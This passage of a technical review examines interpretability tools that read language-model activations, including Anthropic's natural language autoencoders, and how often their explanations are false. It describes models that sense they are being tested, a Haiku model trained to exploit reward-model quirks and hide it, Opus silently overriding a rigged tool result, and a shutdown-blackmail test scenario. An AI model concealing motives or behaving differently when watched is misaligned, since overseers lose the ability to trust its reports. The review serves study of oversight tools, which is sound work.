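High agreement may also be less informative on other tasks. On the secret-word task, the oracle's own knowledge doesn't favor any particular wrong answer. But a verbalizer that has learned that Orrin Vask likes plimmet might well give that answer 20 times out of 20 and be wrong about the subject model every time.

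### Words that an oracle learns not to say

Oracles can also leave out information that is in the activation. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle was worse at reading a model's secrets when it had been trained on activations from that same model. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and trained a separate oracle on each version. The table shows how often three kinds of oracle recovered the hidden word from models fine-tuned only to give clues. The last column also counts close associations accepted by a judge model.

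| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact or close |
|---|---|---|
| The unmodified model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These are averages over five kinds of prompt, including requests unrelated to the secret, so the oracles can't have relied on the clues alone.

The gap was specific to the word. When a subject model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A linear probe on a late layer of the oracle still identified the missing word far more often than the one time in five expected by chance. Bersia and Gaintseva then removed the adapter's changes from a few layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 restored the most probability to the hidden word, which suggests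 that training had changed how the oracle turns what it has read into an answer.

The study doesn't establish why training has this effect. One possible reason is that every training activation contained a trace of the word, but the word was never the answer to a training question, so the oracle learned to disregard the trace. The study covers only one model and five words, and the differences were smaller for subject models trained to refuse all questions about the secret.

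A confidence threshold may not catch these failures, because the affected oracles often gave another word with high confidence. A safer approach is to train the oracle on a version of the subject model that predates the behaviour in question. This is possible when the behaviour came from a known round of fine-tuning, but there may be no such version if it arose during the model's original training.

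### Rebuilding the text before answering

A standard oracle reads the activation and answers the question in a single step, so when its answer is false, nobody can tell whether the reading or the answering went wrong. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, separate reading from answering in a system called AVPO. An *inverter* receives the activation of a text's last token and reconstructs the text, without seeing any question. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, then answers questions from the reconstruction alone.

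If AVPO reconstructed the earlier example, "The ferry to Bergen leaves at nine," and then answered that the passage concerns Norway, a reader could see that the second model had supplied the country. Li and colleagues rebuilt texts to show what verbalizers might be doing internally, and AVPO makes that step visible.

The inverter first learns to copy texts of up to 64 tokens. It then writes eight reconstructions of each training text, and preference training, the technique behind *SAEExplainer*, makes the better ones more likely. The score for each reconstruction is

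R = 0.35 × G + 0.35 × D + 0.30 × A

G measures how well a model can answer a question about the original text's main point using only the reconstruction, and D measures the same for a question about a detail. A is the F1 overlap between the names and numbers in the two texts. If the original contains "Carl", "Reiner" and "2002" and the reconstruction contains "Carl" and "2003", precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and A is 0.4. Invented and omitted names therefore both lower A.

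On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, preference training raised the average score on questions about main points and details from 0.389 to 0.624. An activation oracle trained on the same texts scored 0.423, a LatentQA verbalizer scored 0.475, and a verbalizer called UAV, the best of the other methods, scored 0.492. The model that graded these answers also supplied the rewards in training, so AVPO may have learned to produce whatever that model scores highly. The reconstructions also became more repetitive after preference training. The share in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 37%.

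Another model helped grade a test on unfamiliar material, 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes. The bottom row of the table shows the score of a model that had no information about the patient.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Correct sex | Key finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 100% | 2% |
| UAV | 8% | 87% | 100% | 4% |
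| AVPO | 3% | 10% | 70% | 12% |
| No information | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

AVPO invented far fewer names, but it hardly ever gave the right one. It mostly left names out, which is still better than giving a false name for nearly every patient. The activation clearly contained the patient's sex, since the other verbalizers identified it almost perfectly, but AVPO did no better than a model with no information. The version of AVPO before preference training scored 96% on this question, so training on the reward made the inverter drop a fact it had been able to recover.

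AVPO also limits what a verbalizer can report. Its inverter learns to reproduce the input, so training doesn't teach it to report a secret word that the input doesn't contain. For someone who already has the text, the reconstruction mainly shows how much of the text the activation retains.

### Answers that pass through a few concepts

The verbalizer in a *predictive concept decoder* still describes the subject model's internal state but receives only part of it. Huang, Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce built one for Llama 3.1 8B in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025). Its *encoder* compares each token's activation with 32,768 learned concepts, keeps the 16 that match most strongly and sets the rest to zero. The verbalizer, here called the decoder, receives only these concepts and the question. The encoder never sees the question, so it can't select concepts to fit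 a convenient answer.

The encoder and decoder were trained together on web text. The encoder read the activations from 16 tokens, and the decoder had to predict the next 16 tokens from the selected concepts. The decoder then learned to answer questions about what the subject model assumes about its user. Separately, an automatic pipeline labelled each concept from the passages that activate it most, so a researcher can look up which concepts were behind an answer. In one example, the question was whether the model assumed the user was a man, and the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

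The restriction has mixed effects on accuracy. In one test, the subject model received a request for dangerous instructions disguised as part of a dream, and the decoder had to say what the model was thinking about. The restricted decoder mentioned the harmful act in 50% of cases, while every other method did so in under 30%. With a more complicated disguise, removing the restriction more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

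Removing the restriction also helped in a test with hidden hints. The subject model had to find a large prime number, and the prompt included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When the researchers asked the subject model whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a clever mathematical trick. The decoder without the restriction revealed the hint most often, closely followed by a LatentQA verbalizer. Answers that mentioned a shortcut could still get the details wrong, as when one from the LatentQA verbalizer wrongly described it as a ready-made list of primes.

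The restriction also doesn't stop the decoder from adding its own knowledge, since the decoder is a copy of Llama and retains everything Llama learned. It does let readers check an answer against the decoder's inputs, though there may be many to check. The limit is 16 concepts per token, so a 20-token prompt can bring in up to 320.

Huang and colleagues tried this check on 50 harmful requests that Llama refused. Llama's explanations for refusing usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. The researchers take this as independent evidence for the decoder's claim, but the evidence is weak. The label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be just as active on harmless requests. The decoder had also received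 that concept as input, so the match may explain why the decoder mentioned the law without showing why Llama refused.

A second case has better support. Llama often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the researchers asked the decoder what Llama was considering besides the numbers, it mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake, which is evidence that dates contribute to it. Suppressing the legal concept and checking whether Llama still refuses would test the decoder's other claim in the same way.

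## Anthropic's natural language autoencoders and their false claims

Activation oracles learn from questions that their makers can already answer, which excludes much of what people want to know about a model's internals. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to train a verbalizer without questions or answers. One model describes an activation in English, and a second model rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The first model gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. They call the pair a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA).

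Anthropic has used NLAs to audit Claude models before release, including Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes this use as common. The explanations often identify a text's subject correctly, and they sometimes mention things that are absent from the model's output. They also contain many false statements, and training that greatly improved the reconstructions did not make the false statements rarer.

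### From activation to text and back

An NLA needs three copies of the subject model. One stays unchanged and supplies the activations, another becomes the verbalizer, and the third becomes the *reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activations come from.

1. The subject model reads a text, and software saves the activation at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The software scales the activation to length 1.
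2. A fixed prompt asks the verbalizer for four or five short snippets that describe a vector. The saved activation, multiplied by a constant, goes into the prompt in place of one token's vector.
3. The verbalizer writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
4. The reconstructor reads the explanation and computes its own activation at the last token. A learned formula (multiply by a matrix, then add a vector) turns this into an estimate of the original activation.

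If h is the original activation and ĥ is the estimate, training tries to reduce

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where the average runs over many activations and explanations. The usual measure of quality is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor reduces it to 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

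The loss compares two lists of numbers and doesn't measure whether the verbalizer's sentences are true, or even readable. A false sentence gets the same loss as a true one if the reconstructor produces the same estimate from both. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this makes reconstruction the wrong test of an explanation.

The verbalizer receives neither the text nor a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the missing question an advantage, because a question can suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker can answer plausibly without using the activation. When the researchers trained NLA verbalizers further to answer questions, rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. One of the resulting oracles, asked about a request to bypass electronic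 locks, made up an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

### Training in two stages

Training was unstable when it began with unmodified copies of the subject model. The verbalizer had never been given an activation from a late layer in place of a word, so it produced nonsense. The researchers therefore added a *warm start*, in which both models learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5.

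Claude received passages that broke off at random points and listed the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words. One passage on Korean history stopped at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's list included the formal style of a chronicle, a pattern of quoted speech and the need to finish the word "Joseon", the name of a dynasty. The verbalizer then learned to write such a list from the activation at the break, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. This stage usually brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

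Claude's lists are guesses, based on reading the text, about what another model might represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their instructions steer Claude's answers and introduce unknown biases. The warm start may also teach the verbalizer to invent details. Claude could quote from the passage, but the verbalizer has to imitate those specific sentences from a single activation. When the activation doesn't contain the details, the verbalizer can only guess them.

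Reinforcement learning follows. In each round:

1. The verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation.
2. The reconstructor estimates the activation from each explanation, and ordinary regression moves its estimates closer to the original.
3. The verbalizer becomes more likely to write the explanations that led to small errors.

The verbalizer's training maximises

−log ‖h − ĥ‖² − β × KL(verbalizer ‖ warm-started verbalizer)

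The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. Because of the logarithm, halving the error raises the reward by the same amount whether the error was large or small. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved since the warm start. This penalty, weighted by the constant β, keeps the explanations in fluent English.

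By the end of training, the FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps raised it by a similar amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the rise from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

The explanations also became more informative with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set five tasks in which a grader had to work out a known fact from the explanation, and scores rose for all three Claude models they tried. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on a classification task. The researchers point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing stages of training. A higher FVE also does not guarantee a better NLA. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than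 those for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of the five tasks.

### Which statements to trust

To study false claims, the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary prose, including a text about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out each claim that the text could confirm or refute, judged whether it was true, and recorded how specific it was. Haiku made some mistakes, but the researchers found it generally reliable.

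False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward does not directly encourage confabulation. But *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reran the training on three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved.

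The researchers' main rule for reading these explanations is to look for themes and distrust details. For the Korean text, "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records" is a theme. A claim that the text mentions a man named Jungjong is more specific, and an alleged quotation is more specific still. Themes were true more often than details. Part of the reason must be that a theme fits more texts, since thousands of passages concern Joseon records and few contain any particular sentence. Readers who follow the rule will believe fewer false claims, but they will also discard the most informative part of the explanation.

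Most of the verbalizer's false claims were at least loosely related to the text, so checking whether a detail suits the subject doesn't help. For example, the verbalizer reported a reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* when the text was about Korean historical records but did not include that source. These are the Joseon dynasty's official annals, so a reader who knew some Korean history would find the claim more convincing.

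Repetition is a somewhat better guide to whether a claim is true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations contained each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, so the researchers give a specific claim more weight if it appears at several tokens. Repetition doesn't prove a claim, however, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the same wrong guess could come up at each of them. Broad themes also have more chances to recur than exact quotations do, so the two rules may partly measure the same thing.

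The reconstructor might help check claims, since a claim that is false of the activation should do little to help rebuild it. The researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. The second result suggests why false details survive training. For example, naming a king from the right dynasty still moves the reconstruction towards Korean history, even if the text never mentions that king.

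Both trends were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of individual claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this assessment, reporting that a true account beat fluent alternatives with one, two or four falsified claims in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where chance is 50%.

Readers can check an NLA's claims about a text against the text itself, but these claims matter least, because anyone who has the text can find out what is in it without an NLA. People use NLAs to learn what the model was doing with the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not measure how often claims about this are false, and they say that their results cover only claims about the input. The claim "the model is planning a rhyme" could be a theme, recur at ten tokens and help the reconstructor, but nobody knows how much any of this raises the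 chance that it is true. The researchers still apply the same rules to claims about the model's thinking, and they look for confirmation from other methods.

### Tests for a private code

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could in principle develop a code that no reader would notice. For instance, the order of the snippets might carry information, or the word "formal" might come to mean that the text is about chemistry. The explanation would then be meaningless as English, even if the reconstructor could use it well.

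If the explanations were written in a private code, rewording them without changing their meaning should break it. The researchers shuffled the snippets, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is fairly good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. These tests don't show whether that meaning is true, because a paraphrase of a false sentence is also false.

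Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially. One cut the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictions to make it coherent. The researchers don't count these as signs of a code, because both rewrites remove information. The second result still makes it harder to read the explanations as a set of statements, because at least one of two contradictory claims must be false, yet the reconstructor apparently did better with the contradictions left in. One possible reason is that two incompatible guesses about a text can locate its activation better than either guess alone.

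The warm start seems to prevent a code from forming. In early experiments without it, some runs ended in garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The researchers expect that enough further training would produce a code even with the warm start. A simpler shortcut is to copy the text, and the verbalizer does sometimes quote whole sentences. It can't copy everything, because the explanations are shorter than the training texts.

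The writing quality of the verbalizer's explanations fell steadily during training. The explanations generally agreed strongly with sparse autoencoder features, but this is a loose check because their claims are often more specific than anything a feature represents. For example, a feature for Korean history would be consistent with both true and false claims about a Joseon king.

### A rhyme and a rigged calculator

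In the carrot rhyme from the first section, Opus 4.6 continues a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Earlier work at Anthropic had shown that another Claude model chooses its rhyme word before it starts the second line. The NLA's explanation for Opus at the line break repeatedly mentioned rabbits and also included the invented sentence about a white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the rabbit part by editing the explanation.

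1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" throughout.
2. They ran the original and the edited explanation through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. The difference, Δ, should represent the change from rabbit to mouse.
3. They added this difference to Opus's own activation at the line break, scaled to a chosen fraction α of the activation's length:

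h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

With α at 0.5 or above, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

In a stricter version of the test, the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation, and Opus's rhyme did not change. The same replacement reliably produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where the earlier work had located the plan. Opus's plan may be mainly in another layer or spread over several tokens. The results support the explanation's claim that the activation at the line break is related to the coming rhyme, but not its claim about the white jacket.

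The edit also put the word "mouse" into the explanation, so Δ might have made Opus more likely to write about mice, whatever it had planned. A second experiment addressed this. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's explanations did. This time the edit changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanations, without naming the answer. Steering with the difference made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did.

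The researchers conclude that the explanation captured a belief that influenced the model's choice of number. Šekrst and Geld agree that the activation affects the choice but argue that it need not be a belief, since adding the edit's content could work much like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers lose points. Small changes to the prompt also altered the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

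The other main case came up during Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6. A user set an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told Opus to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then gone back to its own answer instead of the tool's.

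The researchers checked this with an *attribution graph*, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus was still reading the problem. When Opus wrote its final answer, it drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. The graph therefore confirmed the early calculation but showed that the explanation was wrong on one point, because Opus had not entirely ignored the tool's result.

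The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. Because they didn't mention it earlier, the researchers think Opus registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. Only the NLA supports this reading, because the graph traced where the number came from and can't show whether "deception" is the right word.

NLAs are probably best at suggesting where to look, as a third case shows. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the explanations mentioned the eventual language long before Opus used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, they mentioned Russian before the user had written "vodka", and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that somebody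 had translated the prompts in some training data into English but not the answers, and they later found such data. That finding doesn't depend on whether every explanation that led to it was accurate.

### Does the model suspect a test?

Developers test their models for dangerous behaviour in invented scenarios, and the results mean less if a model behaves well because it has recognised the test. Anthropic uses one scenario to test whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion that the situation was staged. But the NLA's explanations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

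Nobody can directly check what Opus believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the NLA's reports of suspicion rise and fall when the suspicion itself should. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated an explanation for each one. A grader model marked every explanation that referred to a test, and they counted a transcript as "aware" if at least one of its explanations was marked.

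The grader had to distinguish references to a test from descriptions of a task. "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness because it refers to a test (the coding benchmark SWE-bench), while "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

That figure would not be enough by itself. If the grader wrongly marked 3% of explanations, and its errors were independent, the share of transcripts with at least one false alarm among 50 explanations would be

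1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

False alarms are much rarer than this in transcripts of real use. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and in both, people were discussing how to design evaluations. Anthropic reports that the rate was below 1% on ordinary conversations from claude.ai.

The study used three manipulations.

- Tests against real use. The researchers compared 16 evaluations with the transcripts of real use. NLA-measured awareness was above 5% on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those ten Opus never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified.
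- Steering. The researchers built a direction from the difference between activations on a prompt that told the model it was being tested and on a matched prompt that didn't. Adding the direction raised NLA-measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness on all six.
- More realistic prompts. Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from somebody who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

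The results all point in the expected direction and show that the explanations track some real difference between tests and ordinary use. It is less certain that this difference is a belief about being tested. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that only registered artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have responded to the manipulations in the same way. The grader's own example illustrates the problem, since a model could represent the format of SWE-bench tasks without concluding anything about its situation.

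Some of the suspicion might also come from the verbalizer. It is a copy of Opus and presumably knows the same benchmarks, so it could recognise a typical SWE-bench problem from an activation that held only the details of a software bug. The researchers think this inference is harder from one activation than from a whole transcript, but they describe that as speculation. Neither comparing tests with real use nor rewriting the prompts can rule it out, because both change what the verbalizer could recognise. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged but adds the idea of a test directly to the activations, so it shows that the verbalizer can report the idea when it is there, but not that Opus had it without steering.

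The percentages depend on the decision to sample 50 tokens and count a single hit as awareness, so they don't measure how strongly or how often Opus suspected a test. If hits were independent, about one marked explanation in 170 would be enough to produce a rate of 26%. Random sampling can also miss suspicion that the model expresses openly. On the blackmail test, NLA-measured awareness was lower than the awareness Opus stated, partly because those statements take up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. But even explanations of the tokens right beside the stated suspicion didn't mention it, and the researchers can't yet say why. They recommend using the measure only to compare one evaluation or condition with another.

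Reading every token would avoid the sampling problem, but explaining each activation takes hundreds of tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Finding a planted motive

The last test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that an earlier Anthropic team had trained to exploit *reward models*, the models that score answers during training on human feedback. The team first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 quirks that all reward models supposedly share. For example, they were said to give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the quirks and to hide that it was doing so.

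The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the subject model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To win, it had to establish that the subject model knew its habits matched documented flaws in reward models; reporting strange behaviour was not enough. The researchers trained both the NLA and the autoencoder on general text that contained none of the invented documents.

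Anthropic reports that, without access to the subject model's training data, auditors won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found explanations that mentioned known reward model biases. The autoencoder had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none that connected them.

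The NLA helped the auditor, though at least 85% of the audits still failed. It also raised the success rate of auditors who could search all the training data. It did not help when the auditor could search only the documents from the first stage of training, because a search for "reward model" soon turned up the Oxford study anyway. It also did not help auditors find many more of the individual quirks.

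Some features of the test made success easier than it would be in practice. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular quirks but never reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also extended the grading rules of the earlier audit so that evidence from a model's internals could count as proof of the motive. They had found that the old rules undervalued such evidence. The change is reasonable, but it favours tools that produce it.

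The researchers believe that the NLA revealed knowledge the subject model had kept hidden. But the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. Like the verbalizers that Li and colleagues tested, it could have supplied the phrase "reward model bias" from its own weights, even if the activation encoded only chocolate. This hardly matters to the auditor, since the secret is in the subject model's weights either way, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether the model was using the idea when it wrote the recipe.

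An auditor could test that by changing the activation or the prompt and predicting what the model will do. So far, NLAs have not helped much with such predictions. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with activation-reading tools predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than agents that only read the transcript.

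## What reconstruction rewards, and attempts to change the reward

Training rewards an NLA for rebuilding activations accurately but doesn't check whether its explanations are true. In experiments on open models, one NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as usual while nearly everything it wrote was false. Changes to the reward have made explanations more accurate, but most of their claims still lack support in the text.

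### Training that starts from falsehoods

In the usual warm start, an NLA learns to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model would represent internally at some point in a text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner (2026), who told Claude to write falsehoods related to each passage instead. For an advertisement about arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's published code to train one NLA on these falsehoods and another on Claude's normal guesses for comparison, both for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

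To measure accuracy, Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new passages into claims and judged each claim against its passage, with partial credit allowed.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's text, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

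By the end, the NLA with the false warm start had almost caught up on reconstruction, although 99.3% of its statements were false.

A simple argument shows why this is possible. Suppose a verbalizer writes "cat" for every text about dogs and "dog" for every text about cats. The reconstructor trains on these explanations, so it learns to turn "cat" into a dog activation, and nothing is lost. More generally, let σ be any rule that swaps explanations for other explanations and can be undone, and let σ⁻¹ undo it. Then

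error(σ ∘ AV, AR ∘ σ⁻¹) = error(AV, AR)

where AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor and ∘ means that one step follows the other. For every truthful pair of models there is a lying pair with exactly the same reconstruction error.

True text has one advantage in practice: both models have already learned English, so a reconstructor has less to learn if "dog" means dog. This probably explains why the false text gave a much lower FVE at first, and perhaps why training made the lying NLA very slightly more truthful. But the penalty that keeps a verbalizer close to its warm start also preserves any falsehoods it learned there, and the normal NLA became less truthful as it trained.

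Zhang and Turner suggest two ways false text could carry so much information. First, it contained a few true words. Even when lying, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the passage correctly, and an NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the final token reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the falsehoods varied with the passage, so a reconstructor could learn, for example, that claims about Portuguese fishing villages tend to go with passages about Latin American crafts.

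They did find that reinforcement learning can remove irrelevant content. In another run, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every one of Claude's guesses. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 of about 780 steps. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, the share of explanations that mentioned the city fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and praise for Carthage used up tokens without helping to tell one activation from another. An irrelevant opinion in the warm start is therefore unlikely to survive as a false report of the subject model's opinions, but a false statement can survive if it helps the reconstructor.

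These results come from one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's usual number of documents. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is much more accurate, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details judged true. Its FVE is 0.61, lower than either Qwen NLA's.

### How much a single claim matters

Someone reading an explanation might hope to test a doubtful claim by changing it and seeing whether the reconstruction gets worse. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tried this on 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The score was

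r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where cos(ĥ, h) is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt activation and the original, and the floor is the average similarity between rebuilt activations and the wrong originals. The explanations scored 0.84 on average. Dingeto then replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative and called the original claim *grounded* if the score fell by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, only 2.1% of claims were grounded. With a threshold of 0.02, the figure was 4.2%.

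The true share is probably higher, because the test misses a lot. In a control experiment on topics that the activations did contain, a similar test detected only 28% of them. Measurements in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, from an NLA for the same model, help to explain why. The rebuilt activation points about 22 degrees away from the original. Changing one word moves it by 1.6 degrees, but almost at right angles to the error that is already there. If the angle were exactly 90 degrees, the new error e would satisfy

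cos e = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

which gives an e of about 22.06 degrees. The error would grow by 0.06 degrees, and this is also the average increase that the study measured after falsifying a single claim. Substituting the explanation of a different text increased the error by 23.86 degrees.

One explanation made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" made that claim false. On average, edits like this raised the error less than light paraphrases did, even though the paraphrases kept every claim intact. The paraphrases raised it by 1.78 degrees. The score is therefore more sensitive to rewording than to a true claim becoming false.

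In the same study, the genuine explanation beat the explanation of another text in all 320 comparisons. It beat falsified versions of itself only about 60% of the time, but that figure may make the NLA look worse than it is, because the study assumes that the genuine explanation is true. According to measurements discussed below, more than 90% of the released Qwen NLA's claims have no support in the text. If an edit replaces one false name with another, neither version should win, and even a perfect judge would score 50% on such edits.

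The details in an explanation together affect reconstruction, even though a single one may hardly matter. In preliminary experiments on Anthropic's public NLAs, another researcher found that replacing every name, number and quotation in an explanation with a different one of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.39. Rewriting the topics and style while keeping the details lowered it by only 0.10. Yet in an NLA that the researcher had trained, about 90% of such details did not appear in the text.

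This seems to conflict with Dingeto, who concludes that the score depends mainly on the general gist of an explanation. Both results make sense if each detail, true or false, gives the reconstructor a little evidence about the kind of text involved. "James" is the wrong name for a man called Mike, but it still suggests an English-speaking man. Changing all such clues would therefore lower the score a lot, even though changing one has little effect.

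Many of the true details may not be in the activation. Probes that Dingeto trained to read specific facts from single activations were right about 6% of the time after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the gist. A truthful verbalizer would often have to leave such details out, and the reward does little to encourage that.

### Useful explanations full of unsupported claims

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* separates an explanation's usefulness from its accuracy. It uses one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three judges, each given different information.

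- The utility judge sees the explanation and a multiple-choice question, but not the text. Some questions are about properties of the text, such as its topic, tense or sentiment. Others ask which of ten passages comes next, or whether the subject model will answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.
- The source-support judge sees both the explanation and the text. It splits the explanation into claims and marks each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported. For the first two verdicts it must quote its evidence.
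- The writing judge sees only the explanation and counts unclear sentences, contradictions and needless repetition.

The table gives results for four NLAs that Anthropic released. The last two columns count contradicted claims as well as unsupported ones.

| Subject model | Properties of the text | Next passage | Claims without support | Share of tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
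| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

A judge that reads only the explanation can pick the right continuation nearly every time, even though at least three quarters of the claims have no support. One example suggests how. In the text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, his surname as "Scott Gellell" and his full name as Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they convey that the passage is about a person's real name, and two resemble "Grizzell".

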